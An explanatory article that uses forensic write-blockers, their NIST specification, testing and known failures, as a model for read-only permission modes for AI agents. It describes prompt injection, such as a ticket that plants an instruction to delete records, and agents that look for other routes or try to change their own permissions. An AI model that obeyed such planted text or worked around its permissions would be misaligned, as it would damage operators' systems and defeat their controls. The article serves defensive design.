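# Forensic write-blockers as a model for read-only permissions for AI agents

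## What write-blockers and read-only agents have in common

A write-blocker is a device or program that sits between a computer and a storage device, such as a hard disk or USB stick. It lets through commands that read data and blocks any that could change it. Police examiners and other investigators use write-blockers when they copy a seized disk, so that copying doesn't alter the original.

AI agents create a similar need. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, with little or no human input between steps. Companies now connect agents to their databases, mailboxes and code, and many would like an agent to look at a system without being able to damage it. A common solution is a read-only mode, which is meant to let the agent inspect the system without changing anything.

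Write-blockers are older than read-only agents and have a formal standard, public test methods and a record of known failures. It is less clear how much of their design carries over to agents, and no published work appears to develop the comparison into a full proposal. The closest work is *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which describes an agent that examines evidence through 18 read-only tools. An attacker's instructions cannot alter the case through those tools, but any tool the examiner attaches separately gives the attacker another route.

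### Why a seized disk must not change

The *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012) sets out the rule for police forces in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that no action by the police or their agents should change data that a court may later rely on. The rule follows from the law on documents, which requires the prosecution to show that the evidence is "no more and no less" than it was when the police first took possession of it. Coastal Carolina University's *Disk Imaging*, a forensics course page, warns that a court is likely to refuse damaged or altered evidence, which lawyers call spoliated. Even if the disk is unchanged, the defence may allege that the examiner altered it, as CGSecurity's *Forensics* points out, and an examiner who used no write protection cannot refute the allegation.

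Keeping a disk unchanged is harder than it sounds, because a computer can alter a disk as soon as someone plugs it in. The operating system treats the new disk as one that it is about to use. CGSecurity lists some of what may follow:

- The system opens the disk's file system automatically, and in doing so updates the date of last use and a counter.
- Linux finishes any changes that the previous computer had logged but not completed.
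- Windows creates hidden folders, for example for its recycle bin.
- An indexing program adds files of its own.
- Malicious software on the examiner's machine tries to infect the disk.

Opening a file can also update the record of when someone last opened it. That record may itself be evidence of what the suspect looked at and when.

This background writing can amount to hundreds of commands each time a computer starts. For *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006), staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used an instrument to record the commands passing between a computer and its drive as they started and shut down nine operating systems. Windows XP Pro issued 967 write commands while starting and another 272 while shutting down. Red Hat Linux 7.1 issued 759 at start-up, 166 at login and 297 at shutdown. Two versions of DOS, a much simpler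 system, issued none. These systems are now very old, and the counts cover an ordinary start and stop, so they do not show how many writes would reach a second disk that an examiner had just plugged in. Windows still writes in the background, however. SEC Consult's *Forensics gone wrong?*, which describes tests with a file dated June 2025, notes that Windows automatically writes its own records to a folder called System Volume Information.

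Examiners connect the disk through a write-blocker, make a complete copy (an image) and analyze the copy. The guiding principle of *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition*, guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), is to minimize changes to the source data. Its definition of a write-blocker includes hardware, software configurations and applications.

Examiners compare hashes to check that nothing changed. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a body of data. According to *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman et al., 2022), a suitable hashing method has to be quick to compute, give a different result after any change to the data, and make it unreasonably hard to find two different files with the same hash. The examiner hashes the disk before and after the work, and if the two hashes match, the data that were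 hashed have not changed. The examiner can also compare the hash of the image with that of the disk, and a second examiner who images the same disk later should get the same hash.

A hash can complement a write-blocker but cannot replace one, because it reveals a change only after it has happened. A mismatch also doesn't show what changed or who was responsible. And comparing hashes works only if nothing else is changing the data. This is true of a seized disk in an evidence room, but ordinary users change a company's live database all day, so hashes taken before and after an agent used it would differ whether or not the agent had changed anything.

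### How an agent reads and acts

A language model on its own only produces output, usually text. It acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as a file search, a database query or an email sender. To call a tool, the model writes out the tool's name and inputs. An ordinary program around the model then runs the function and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Many AI applications find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting applications to servers that offer tools.

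Suppose a software company uses an agent to handle its support tickets, and a customer reports that the export button has stopped working. The agent makes two read calls, one to fetch the ticket and one to search for similar complaints, and learns that the company fixed the fault last week. It then makes two write calls, one to send the customer a reply and one to close the ticket. For agents, a write is any operation that changes state outside the agent, including deleting, sending and publishing. The term is broader than it is for a disk because it includes actions such as sending an email, which alters no evidence but cannot be recalled.

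Now suppose the ticket also contains an instruction to delete the customer's earlier tickets. The agent receives this instruction as text, much as it received the company's instructions. The Model Context Protocol project explained in a March 2026 blog post that language models follow instructions in the content they read and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. The agent may well delete the earlier tickets if it has a tool for doing so.

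### The appeal of the comparison and its difficulties

A write-blocker stops the same commands regardless of who sent them or why, whether the examiner is careless, the copying software has a fault, or a virus has taken over the workstation. The disk's safety depends on the blocker rather than on the user's judgement, which is why NIST tests write-blockers.

An agent's judgement is in doubt because of prompt injection and ordinary unpredictability. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* warns customers that an agent's actions can vary each time they send the same prompt, and can change significantly when someone adds a tool. An operator can instruct the agent to change nothing, but the agent may misread that instruction or follow a later one instead. A blocker puts the enforcement point, the component that refuses forbidden operations, outside the model, so it can still refuse a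 deletion that an attacker has persuaded the agent to attempt.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach annotations to its own tools, such as a "read-only" label. The MCP project says explicitly that these labels "aren't enforcement", since an untrustworthy server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway.

Blocking writes is also closely related to least privilege, an older principle in computer security that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Forensic examiners apply this principle too. They may need an administrator's account to copy data from a computer that is still running, but SWGDE advises running the copying software with the least privilege that lets it collect the data sought. Write-blocking and least privilege differ in how they treat reading. A write-blocker should give access to everything on the disk, including deleted material,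 because an examiner who misses something may reach the wrong conclusion. Least privilege would restrict reading as well. An agent that answers questions about invoices doesn't need to see the payroll, and a read-only mode alone will not prevent the agent from reading it.

The first problem with the comparison is that many agents are meant to change the system they work on. An examiner writes to the image and the report, and never has to put anything back on the suspect's disk. But a support agent that can't answer customers or close tickets leaves most of the job to someone else. Cloudflare, a network and security company, had this problem with its own staff. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that the company called read-only "a good starting point", but that people in engineering, design, sales and customer support then began asking for tools that could take action.

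A deeper difficulty is that a blocker cannot judge intent. An agent might close a ticket because the company has solved the problem or because an attacker's text told it to, and the blocker receives the same tool call with the same ticket number in both cases. Tying the agent to a person's permissions limits the damage but does not remove the ambiguity. In Cloudflare's *WriteGuard*, an agent works with the permissions of the employee who uses it, so it can close an issue only if that employee can. When the employee does have permission, the agent can close the issue for good reasons or bad. *Agentic Daisy AI Agent Firewall*, which describes a plugin that checks what agents write to a WordPress site, acknowledges the same limit. The plugin controls what an agent tries to do but cannot tell whether someone manipulated the agent into trying it.

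A forensic write-blocker only has to distinguish reads from writes, because every write to an evidence disk is unwanted. When some writes are wanted, the type of operation is no longer enough to determine which operations to block.

### Four questions for any read-only arrangement

Whether the write-blocker is a good model therefore depends on the system, and four questions help to decide it.

To keep an agent read-only, a control must cover every route by which the agent can reach a resource, such as a tool, a shell command (an instruction typed directly to the operating system) or a direct call with a stored credential. A hardware write-blocker sits on the cable between the computer and the disk, and while the disk is connected that way, the computer has no other route to it. Software offers weaker assurance, even in forensics. CGSecurity gives two Linux commands that are supposed to make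 a disk read-only, but reports that its own recovery program, TestDisk, still opens the disk for writing. Agents usually have several routes. Google Cloud lets customers block agents from using tools that write, but the rule does not cover tools from servers outside Google Cloud. Changes that someone makes directly in a site's database also bypass the WordPress plugin.

Write-blockers and read-only agents both depend on knowing the set of possible operations and sorting them correctly into reads and writes. A disk accepts a limited set of commands, and the formal requirements for write-blockers sort them into categories. An agent's operations are more open-ended, because anyone who runs a server can add a tool, and because one tool may both read and write. For example, a tool that runs database queries can read or delete data depending on the text of the query. So it matters how the enforcement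 point treats an operation that nobody has classified. An allow-list permits only the operations it names, so it blocks an unclassified one, while a block-list lets it through. Even an allow-list will let writes through if someone has mistakenly listed a tool that writes as one that only reads.

*Can the task be done without writes?* An agent that looks for the cause of a fault or summarises a year of complaints can finish its work by reading, provided that its answer to the user does not count as a write. The support agent cannot, because it has to send replies and close tickets. Staging offers some middle ground by holding proposed writes in a copy or a queue until a person or a program checks and applies them. The support agent might draft the reply and propose closing the ticket, and an employee would approve both. Staging resembles the examiner's habit of working on an image, except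 that examiners never copy their changes back to the original. The agent's changes are meant to be copied back, so the reviewer must still decide which ones to accept.

Blocking all writes to a seized disk usually leaves little risk to the evidence, because the danger was that it would be altered. An agent can do damage without changing any record. It may give its user a false account, perhaps because an attacker planted a sentence in a ticket, and the user may act on it. It may also leak data through an external read, a request that fetches information but also sends some out, for example in a web address that contains a customer's private details. An enforcement point that sorts operations by whether they change the company's own systems would let that request pass.

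## The NIST standard for hardware write-blockers

In the early 2000s, NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing project began defining what a write-blocker must do so that laboratories could test theirs. The main result was NIST's *Hardware Write Blocker Device (HWB) Specification* (2004), a short document whose requirements came from people who had used write-blockers in investigations. It is technically a specification, not a standard, because NIST did not take it through the formal process of the International Organization for Standardization. It remains in use. NIST's *Hardware Write Block* (2017), the project's web page, still listed hardware write-block specifications after an update in February 2026.

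### What the device does with a command

A hardware write-blocker splits the connection between a computer and its drive into two segments, one from the computer to the blocker and one from the blocker to the drive. Only what the blocker sends over the second segment can affect the drive.

The two segments can use different command sets. Many drives of the period used ATA, while others used SCSI. One of the first blockers on the market received SCSI commands from the computer and sent ATA commands to the drive.

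James Lyle of NIST, who wrote *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices*, lists four common ways for a blocker to handle a command:

- It forwards the command to the drive.
- It substitutes another command, as it must whenever the two segments use different command sets.
- It simulates the command by answering without consulting the drive. For example, a blocker that already knows the drive's size can simply report it.
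- It refuses the command, sends the drive nothing, and reports either success or failure to the computer.

A blocker may report success for a write it has blocked, because reporting failure can make some computers lock up. One comment in NIST's *Hardware Write Block (HWB) Specification Version 1.0 Comments and Responses* (2004) warned that Windows becomes unpredictable when a write is reported as failed. But a false success can mislead the examiner. Another comment described an antivirus program that finds several viruses on a protected disk and appears to remove them, although the blocker has stopped every change. The commenter asked whether the examiner should be notified, and NIST ruled this out of scope. The evidence is safe in either case, so the choice matters little to a forensic laboratory, but it would matter more to an agent, which might plan its next steps assuming that its change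 had gone through.

### From "block all writes" to the final rule

*Testing Write Blockers* (Lyle, 2006) begins with the rule most people would probably write first, that a write-blocker should block all write commands sent to a hard drive. The rule is ambiguous because "write command" has no clear meaning. If it means any command with "write" in its name, the blocker will stop WRITE DMA, the usual command for storing data on newer systems of the time, but not SECURITY ERASE UNIT, which erases the drive. The paper's table of further unsafe commands includes eight without "write" in their names, one of which, DOWNLOAD MICROCODE, replaces the drive's internal software.

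The second version of the rule therefore says that a blocker should block all *modifying* commands. Under the specification, an operation is modifying if it meets any of six conditions:

1. It changes stored data directly, which includes adding or deleting data.
2. It could change stored data.
3. It is a step that has to come before a change.
4. The specifications for the interface do not define it.
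5. It alters how the drive appears to the computer.
6. It alters any of the drive's adjustable settings.

The third condition covers commands such as SECURITY ERASE PREPARE, which erases nothing itself but must be issued before a drive will carry out SECURITY ERASE UNIT. The first draft of NIST's *Hardware Write Blocker Device (HWB) Specification* (2003) listed it under "configuration". NIST's *Hardware Write Blocker (HWB) Assertions and Test Plan* (2005), also a draft, listed it as modifying. The fourth condition treats undefined commands as writes because nobody can say in general what they will do to a drive.

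There are three other categories. A read operation returns data from specified locations on the drive. An information operation returns data that is not stored on the medium, such as the drive's size. "Other non-modifying" covers any remaining operation that does no damage, such as putting the drive into an idle state. NIST assigned operations to the modifying category first and sorted only the rest into the other three, so an operation that both reads and changes data counts as modifying.

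The specification sorts commands by operation because a single command can contain several operations. For example, the ATA command SMART, which handles a drive's records of its own condition, has one sub-command that reads a log and another that writes to one. The test plan places these sub-commands in different categories.

Even with "modifying" defined, the second version of the rule wrongly implied that a blocker either stops each command or passes it on unchanged. A blocker that receives USB commands and sends ATA commands has to translate everything it passes on. The 2003 draft had made the problem worse by requiring a blocker to transmit every non-modifying command in an equivalent form. Commenters objected that a blocker could often protect a drive better by altering a command or answering it in the drive's place. For instance, if a computer requested a permanent change to the drive's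 reported size, the blocker might make the change temporary.

NIST rewrote the rule as HWB-RM-01. A blocker must not "transmit any modifying category operation to a protected storage device" at any time during its operation, whatever it has received from the computer. This final rule restricts what the blocker sends and leaves the method to the designers. It therefore also covers a blocker that mistakenly translates a harmless request into a write, or that issues a write of its own when someone switches it on.

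A box that transmitted nothing at all would satisfy HWB-RM-01, but an examiner could not use it. Three more requirements deal with access to the data:

- HWB-RM-02: the blocker must return the data that a read operation requests.
- HWB-RM-03: when it answers an information operation, it must not alter anything that the computer needs in order to find and reach the data. If a blocker reported too few sectors (the small numbered blocks that make up a drive), copying software might stop early and miss evidence.
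- HWB-RM-04: it must report to the computer any error that the drive reports.

### Sorting five commands

The National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* (2006), which NIST prepared, describes September 2005 tests of a blocker called the MyKey NoWrite. The table below applies the specification to five of the commands that NIST sent to the blocker.

| Command and code | Category | Reason | Response of the MyKey NoWrite |
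|---|---|---|---|
| READ DMA (C8) | Read | Returns data from specified locations | Forwarded it |
| WRITE DMA (CA) | Modifying | Changes stored data directly | Refused it |
| SECURITY ERASE UNIT (F4) | Modifying | Deletes stored data directly | Refused it |
| IDENTIFY DRIVE (EC) | Information | Returns a description of the drive | Answered from stored values |
| Reserved code (01) | Modifying | No specification defines it | Refused it |

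The blocker can sort all five without examining any data, because each command has a numerical code. Some commands, such as SMART, also need a sub-code. Checking these codes is much simpler than working out what the text of a database query will do.

Simulated responses can be slightly wrong, as with IDENTIFY DRIVE. The MyKey NoWrite reads the drive's identification data once, when the power comes on, and returns that same data to the computer from then on, even if a later command has changed the number of sectors that users can reach.

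### Allow-lists and block-lists

An ATA command code has 256 possible values. In ATA-7, the version current when Lyle wrote the paper, about 70 were commands in general use. More than 30 others were retired or obsolete commands from earlier versions. The rest included codes reserved for future use and codes that each manufacturer could use as it wished, often without documenting them.

The set of write commands also kept changing. Lyle counted 21 across the seven versions of ATA published between 1994 and 2004, and only four of these appeared in every version. A block-list compiled from ATA-4 in 1998 would have lacked ten write commands that later versions added by 2004.

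Lyle's talk compares the two designs. A blocker with a block-list can always read a drive, even if the drive uses a new read command, but it also lets through any new write command. A blocker with an allow-list always stops writes but cannot use new read commands. Letting a write through is the much greater risk, because an examiner will usually notice a failed read and can try another device, whereas a write may destroy evidence before anyone notices.

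HDL, a software write-blocker from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), ran under DOS and intercepted commands on their way to the BIOS, the built-in software through which DOS programs can reach a disk. *Disk Drive I/O Commands and Write Blocking* (Lyle, Mead and Rider, 2007) compares four versions of HDL. Version 0.4 used a block-list and predated a group of commands introduced for drives larger than 8 GB, so it let one of them, Extended Write, through. Version 0.5 blocked that command but still allowed all but four of the undefined command codes.

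From version 0.7, the RCMP used an allow-list because it was uncertain what some of the more obscure commands did. The allow-list in version 0.7 also blocked Read Drive Type and Extended Seek, two harmless commands that should be allowed under NIST's specification for software blockers. Version 0.8 allowed Read Drive Type again. An allow-list needs such corrections from time to time, but wrongly blocking a harmless command does not damage the disk.

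The hardware specification counts every undefined operation as modifying, so a blocker has to refuse any operation it does not recognize. This amounts to an allow-list, although the specification does not explicitly require one. The MyKey NoWrite works this way and allows only 11 commands from the computer. When NIST sent it 23 commands from the read group, only eight resulted in a command to the drive, and for two of those the blocker substituted a different read command. NIST's report still counts the requirement on reading as met. Two widely used imaging programs read the drive through the blocker without trouble, and both used only READ DMA.

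### How NIST tests a blocker

NIST defined four methods for testing write-blockers because it found that it was not enough to connect a drive, try to write to it or format it, and check whether anything had changed. Which method a laboratory can use depends on whether it has a command generator and a protocol analyzer. A command generator is a program that sends chosen commands, including ones that ordinary software rarely issues. A protocol analyzer is an instrument that records the commands passing along a cable.

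The *operational* method needs neither a command generator nor an analyzer. The tester tries to change the drive using ordinary operating systems and forensic programs, then compares hashes. This test is realistic, but the tester doesn't know which commands the programs issued. The *observational* method adds an analyzer to the same activities, which shows exactly which commands the blocker received, though many others may remain untested. The *indirect* method uses only a generator. It sends a wider range of commands but detects only those with a visible effect on the drive or on the data returned. The *detailed* method uses both to send every feasible command code and record what comes out of the blocker.

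NIST built nine test cases from these methods.

| Case | Method | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| HWB-01 | Detailed | Sends every feasible command code and records which commands reach the drive |
| HWB-02 | Indirect | Uses each defined write command to send a unique message to a unique place, then searches the drive for the messages |
| HWB-03 | Observational | Tries to change the drive with ordinary software and records the commands on both sides of the blocker |
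| HWB-04 | Operational | Tries to change the drive with ordinary software and compares hashes from before and after |
| HWB-05 | Indirect | Uses each defined read command to fetch data that the tester already knows |
| HWB-06 | Observational | Copies the drive with forensic software and records the commands |
| HWB-07 | Operational | Copies the drive with forensic software and checks that the copy is accurate and complete |
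| HWB-08 | Indirect | Requests the drive's size and checks the answer |
| HWB-09 | Indirect | Tries to read beyond the end of the drive and checks that the computer receives an error |

The draft test plan does not require a laboratory to run all nine test cases. Every laboratory runs HWB-09. Those with an analyzer also run HWB-03 and HWB-06, and those without one run HWB-04 and HWB-07. Whether a laboratory runs the other cases depends on the equipment it has, so a blocker may pass after only three test cases.

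For HWB-03 and HWB-04, the tester uses ordinary software to trigger as many different writes as possible. The tester starts a computer from the protected drive, then tries to restore an old image onto the drive and to create, copy and delete files. The plan calls for both a small and a large drive because ATA drives above about 138 GB need different commands.

### Why an unchanged hash can mislead

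The operational method compares hashes, as examiners do in their casework. Matching hashes show that the drive did not change during the test, but not that the blocker would protect another drive. Lyle gives the example of a blocker that stops the write commands in older versions of ATA but lets newer ones through. If a tester sends the newer commands to an old drive that does not support them, the drive ignores them and the hash stays the same. If an examiner later uses the blocker with a modern drive, the same commands could overwrite evidence. A protocol analyzer would have exposed the fault because it records the commands themselves.

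A hash can also match because the test never produced the command that the blocker mishandles. Even a test with hundreds of writes may exercise only one write command. Windows XP Professional issued 967 writes in a single start-up, all of them WRITE DMA, while Windows NT 4.0 issued 452 at start-up, all of them WRITE MULTIPLE. A blocker could therefore stop hundreds of writes from one system and none from the other.

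Programs issue some commands only when something goes wrong. Lyle and colleagues monitored several common copying and imaging programs under DOS and saw only 10 of the 22 commands in a typical BIOS. One of the 10, Read Long, appeared only after they simulated a bad sector and an imaging program tried another way to read it. A few routine tasks would similarly be a weak test of an agent's read-only mode, since the agent might try an unfamiliar tool only after its usual one failed.

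NIST later wrote programs that let laboratories test more commands without an analyzer. Livelsberger (2012), in *An Alternate Methodology for Validating Hardware Write Block Devices*, describes one program, try_write, that sends each write command to a different place on the drive. If a sector changes, its position identifies the command that got past the write-blocker. Livelsberger reported that the programs so far implemented 15 of the 17 ATA write commands in the standards and four of the 20 SCSI write commands.

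### What the published tests found

NIST sent the MyKey NoWrite 29 commands from the write group, including WRITE DMA and SECURITY ERASE UNIT, and none reached the drive. In a more realistic test, an imaging program issued 42 reads and 20 writes, and an analyzer between the blocker and the drive recorded only the reads. The WiebeTech Forensic SATADock also met all four requirements, according to the Department of Justice's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* (2006).

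But these results depend on a narrower idea of a modifying command than the specification's. The MyKey NoWrite blocks the permanent form of SET MAX ADDRESS, a command that changes how large the drive appears to be, but allows the temporary form. Allowing the temporary form is useful because it can give an examiner access to an area that the drive normally hides. When the device starts up, it also sends the drive SET FEATURES, a command that adjusts settings. Read literally, the fifth and sixth conditions make both commands modifying, but the test plan leaves them uncategorized and lets the manufacturer decide how to handle uncategorized commands.

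NIST was also lenient with the FastBloc IDE blocker. Lyle and colleagues report that it let through DOWNLOAD MICROCODE and FORMAT TRACK, both of which the draft test plan lists as modifying commands. They thought neither was likely to matter in practice. Using DOWNLOAD MICROCODE to reprogram a drive takes model-specific information that is not generally available, and FORMAT TRACK had disappeared from the current ATA specifications, although it could still erase information on an older drive that supported it. Their assessment is reasonable for a careful examiner using ordinary software, but it rests on what is likely to happen, and the specification covers any modification that is possible.

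The clearest failure came later, when Livelsberger tested three blockers from three leading manufacturers and noticed that, with one of them, a single sector of the drive kept changing. That blocker was letting the WRITE 16 command through over USB. Its firmware dated from 2008, and the fault had been fixed by the time of the talk in 2012.

Livelsberger did not think examiners needed to worry much about past cases, because all the operating systems tested used a different command, WRITE 10, and the blocker also reported the drive to the computer as read-only. Modern operating systems try to avoid writing to a drive reported as read-only, but older versions of Linux do not. Like a read-only annotation on an agent's tool, such a report is a useful backup to a blocker that refuses writes but would be a poor replacement for one.

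Serious faults seem to be uncommon in forensic tools generally. NIST (2022) reported that, of more than 250 widely used tools tested, most could do their job with only minor anomalies. Write-blockers were only one type of tool in that group. NIST has limited resources for testing, and each result applies to a particular device with particular internal software. NIST therefore also shares its methods through a programme called Federated Testing, so that laboratories can test their own equipment and exchange reports.

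### The conditions that make the device work

The specification assumes that anything able to change the data has to pass through the interface between the computer and the drive, and it doesn't cover what the drive does internally. That assumption was safer for the magnetic disks of 2004 than for solid-state drives, which can erase discarded data on their own, as Lyle and colleagues noted in their 2022 review of digital investigation techniques.

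The blocker must also recognize the commands it receives. ATA commands have one-byte codes and published specifications, and people have agreed for decades on what most of the common codes do, so an ATA blocker can refuse the rest. Even so, one manufacturer's product let through WRITE 16, which was in the published standards.

NIST also assumed that the environment is "non-hostile". One commenter objected that a malicious program could permanently damage a drive behind a blocker that met the first draft's requirements. NIST replied that it meant only that the user would not try to bypass the blocker, and it placed misuse outside the specification. A sound blocker will still stop a virus from writing to the drive, but it cannot stop a person from unplugging the drive and connecting it somewhere else.

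The same round of comments led NIST to drop an optional feature from the 2003 draft that would have let the user choose whether a drive was protected. A commenter had strongly disagreed with it, arguing that a forensic device should have no setting with which a user could change its state. Both decisions are harder to carry over to agents. An agent that is following an attacker's instructions, or is just persistent, may look for another route or try to change its own permissions, so its operator cannot assume that the agent, as the blocker's user, will cooperate.

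The broad definition of a modifying operation is practical only because every write to an evidence disk is unwanted. The blocker can refuse even commands that are probably harmless, and the examiner loses at most some convenience or a faster way to read the disk.

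## When forensic examiners cannot rely on a write-blocker

A hardware write-blocker stops a computer from changing a disk, but the disk can still change its own data. CGSecurity notes that a disk may update its health records each time it receives power. More seriously, a solid-state drive may erase deleted files while an examiner is copying it, and a software substitute for a write-blocker may itself write to the disk. A write-blocker cannot protect evidence in the memory of a running computer.

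### Solid-state drives

A solid-state drive (SSD) keeps data in flash memory chips. It writes data in units called pages but can erase only whole blocks, each made up of many pages. To reuse the space of a deleted file, it must move any pages still in use to another block and then erase the old one, a process called garbage collection. The drive's controller, a small built-in processor, can do this while the drive is idle, so that empty space is ready for the next write. The process is invisible to the computer, which requests data by sector number, as it would from a magnetic disk. The controller keeps a map of where each sector's data is currently stored in the chips.

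Garbage collection matters to examiners because deleted files are often evidence. Deleting a file from a magnetic disk usually just marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. With an SSD, the operating system can also send a TRIM command, which identifies sectors that are no longer needed. The drive's controller may then erase them at any time. Portland State University's *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media*, a course page, warns that garbage collection resumes as soon as the drive has power, even behind a hardware write-blocker. The blocker cannot prevent this because the erasing starts inside the drive, without a command passing through the blocker.

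*A Comprehensive Black-box Methodology for Testing the Forensic Characteristics of Solid-state Drives* (Bonetti, Viglione and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that Bell and Boddington reported in 2010. Bell and Boddington put text files on an SSD, ran a quick format and measured how much they could still recover. A quick format leaves most of the data on a magnetic disk in place. On the SSD, garbage collection started after almost three minutes, and the drive wiped all its contents within minutes. The same thing happened when they moved the drive to a write-blocker straight after the format, so the computer could not have been sending the erase commands. They suggested that the controller was reading the file system's record of free space and erasing whatever was listed as unused. If so, an SSD could destroy evidence without receiving a TRIM command.

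Bonetti and colleagues could not reproduce this result, even with the same drive, firmware and scripts and with help from Bell and Boddington. They then tested SSDs from Samsung, Corsair and Crucial with an operating system that did not send TRIM. They waited up to 16 hours after a quick format, but none of the drives performed garbage collection. With TRIM, under Windows 7, the Samsung drive wiped itself within ten seconds of a quick format. The Corsair drive erased only certain areas. Bonetti and colleagues recovered one of the 29,545 files stored in those areas and 71,607 of the 71,610 stored elsewhere.

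*Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (King and Vidas, 2011), a larger comparison, also points to TRIM as the cause of data loss. King and Vidas tested 16 drives and could recover nearly all the data without TRIM, but at most 27% of blocks with it. The suspect's own computer sends the TRIM command, usually before the police arrive, so the examiner usually doesn't cause the loss.

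An examiner who powers up the drive could still lose data if the controller had not finished erasing. Afonin (2025), in *What TRIM, DRAT, and DZAT Really Mean for SSD Forensics*, argues that this rarely matters. Most current drives return zeros for a trimmed sector immediately, even if the controller has not yet erased the chips, so an ordinary read would not have recovered the data. Afonin advises connecting the drive to a hardware write-blocker and imaging it at once. Reading the chips directly may recover more in a few cases, but it is expensive and can damage the drive. When Bonetti and colleagues tried it with a $29 clip, they recovered a fragmented, incomplete file.

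Vieyra, Scanlon and Le-Khac (2019), in *Solid State Drive Forensics*, tested whether SSDs keep changing in ways that alter their hashes. They used 12 new drives, two each of six models, with TRIM on for one drive in each pair and off for the other. They filled the drives in four stages and deleted some of the data at each stage. They then imaged each drive immediately, after an hour and after eight more hours, leaving it powered on and idle in between. Across all 144 images, the three hashes from each drive at each stage matched.

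This is good evidence that examiners can still use hashes on SSDs, but it has limits. As Vieyra and colleagues say, the data in the chips may have been changing all along, because a hash covers only what the drive returns. TRIM often takes effect within seconds, so most of the erasing was probably over before the first image was complete. The drives were also new, and Afonin notes that some older SSDs may return different data each time someone reads a trimmed sector. Two images of such a drive could have different hashes even if nobody has tampered with it.

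Afonin also warns that some write-blockers may stop ordinary writes but let TRIM through, because it is a separate command. To check, an examiner writes a known phrase to one sector of a spare drive, reconnects the drive through the blocker, sends TRIM for that sector and looks for the phrase. If the phrase is gone, the blocker has failed, because NIST's requirements cover any command that could change stored data.

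### Read-only mounts

An operating system has to mount a disk's file system to make its files available to users and programs. Linux can mount a file system read-only, which stops users from changing the files, but the file system may still write to the disk. An examiner without a hardware device who treats such a mount as a free write-blocker might therefore change the disk. When a user asked on a Linux mailing list whether it was normal for a read-only mount to do this, Chinner (2024), in *Modification of block device by R/O mount*, replied that it was.

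Mounting a drive as read-only can still change it, usually because of the journal, a log in which the file system records changes before making them. If the computer loses power partway through a change, the journal shows what is left to do. Linux "replays" the journal the next time someone mounts the file system, completing the unfinished changes even if the mount is read-only. A seized computer that lost power suddenly may well have unfinished changes in its journal.

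*Linux for computer forensic investigators* (Suhanov, 2009) describes Linux changing a damaged disk that used ext3, a common Linux file system of the time. Linux displayed a message that it would enable write access during recovery, then repaired the file system. The recorded time of the last write moved from 17:41 to 18:02, and a flag showing that the file system needed recovery disappeared. Suhanov also tested several Linux CDs designed for forensic work. Before the examiner had given any command, some mounted evidence disks during startup and sometimes changed them.

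An examiner can prevent the replay with a further mount option, which depends on the file system. Portland State University lists "noload" for ext4, "norecovery" for XFS and "nologreplay" for Btrfs. It adds that some file systems may also update their last-mount time, even when mounted read-only.

A software update can change what a read-only mount does. In *RO mount of ext4 filesystem causes writes*, a 2023 discussion among Linux developers, a user reported that read-only mounts had never modified a set of disk images before, but that every mount now caused a few small writes. The user traced the likely cause to a March 2023 revision of the ext4 code.

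Portland State University therefore advises examiners to set the whole device to read-only before mounting it, to use the right mount option as well, and to prefer a hardware write-blocker for evidence that may go to court. CGSecurity found that its own program could still write to a device set to read-only, which supports that preference. However, hardware alone does not guarantee protection. An SD memory card has a small write-protect switch, but the card does not enforce it, so the protection depends on the computer doing so.

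A read-only mount restricts the user but not the system that carries out the user's request. The same problem can arise with an agent. If it only asks to read an unread email, the mail system may still mark the message as read, and the person who was supposed to answer it may overlook it.

### Running computers and phones

Some evidence exists only while a computer is switched on. Its memory may hold encryption keys, open network connections and running programs. Forensics Wiki's *Write blockers* points out that an examiner would have to switch the computer off to fit a hardware write-blocker, which would erase the memory. Write-blockers are also no use for collecting data from cloud storage or extracting it from a phone over USB.

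An examiner who switches off a computer with an encrypted disk may get a perfect copy that nobody can read. SWGDE accepts that working on the computer while it is running may be the only chance to get the data. Removing the disk is not always an option either, because some computers have storage fixed to the main circuit board, and others have a security chip that ties the data to that machine.

To copy a running computer's memory, the examiner has to run a program on that computer, and the program uses some of the memory. SWGDE warns that live access may change dates on the system and its files and can make the system unstable. The memory also keeps changing, so nobody can make the same copy again later, and even a single copy may combine parts from different moments, an effect examiners call smear.

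To limit the damage, SWGDE advises examiners to run trusted programs from media they control and generally to collect the data that will disappear soonest first. Its suggested order starts with running processes and network connections and ends with the disk. The order can change with the circumstances. For example, copying the memory may crash some systems, so the examiner should leave that step until the end on those systems.

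Examiners have had to change their original routine for phones. Vieyra and colleagues explain that a phone's memory changes whenever someone turns the phone on, and most extraction tools need it to be running. The examiner may also have to install a small program on the phone or remove a lock. A hash from before the extraction would not match one from afterwards, so examiners hash the extracted image and use that hash to check later copies. A match shows that the image has not changed since the extraction. It does not show that the phone stayed the same between its seizure and the extraction, but courts still accept evidence from phones every day.

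An examiner may need to deliberately change even an ordinary disk. Some drives hide an area from the operating system, and Portland State University says that examiners must copy this area too. Some imaging tools can expose the area temporarily and then hide it again. A Linux command can also expose it permanently, in which case the examiner should document having modified the drive.

### The ACPO principles

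The police in the United Kingdom have had written rules for these situations for more than two decades. SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide*, an account by someone who worked on the guide, says that its drafters submitted a version to the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO) in March 1998. The fifth version, by Williams, contains four principles:

1. The police and anyone acting for them should not change data that a court may later rely on.
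2. Anyone who finds it necessary to access original data must be competent to do so, and must be able to explain in evidence why the access was relevant and what its effects were.
3. Investigators should create and keep an audit trail of every process they apply to the evidence. Someone from outside the investigation should be able to check that work and reach the same result.
4. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for making sure that everyone follows the law and these principles.

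A write-blocker helps examiners follow the rule against changing data. The rule on competence allows exceptions, since someone will occasionally have to work on the original. That person must be able to answer questions about what happened. A log might record that a program ran at 14:05, but a court may also want to know why the examiner chose that program and which files it could have altered.

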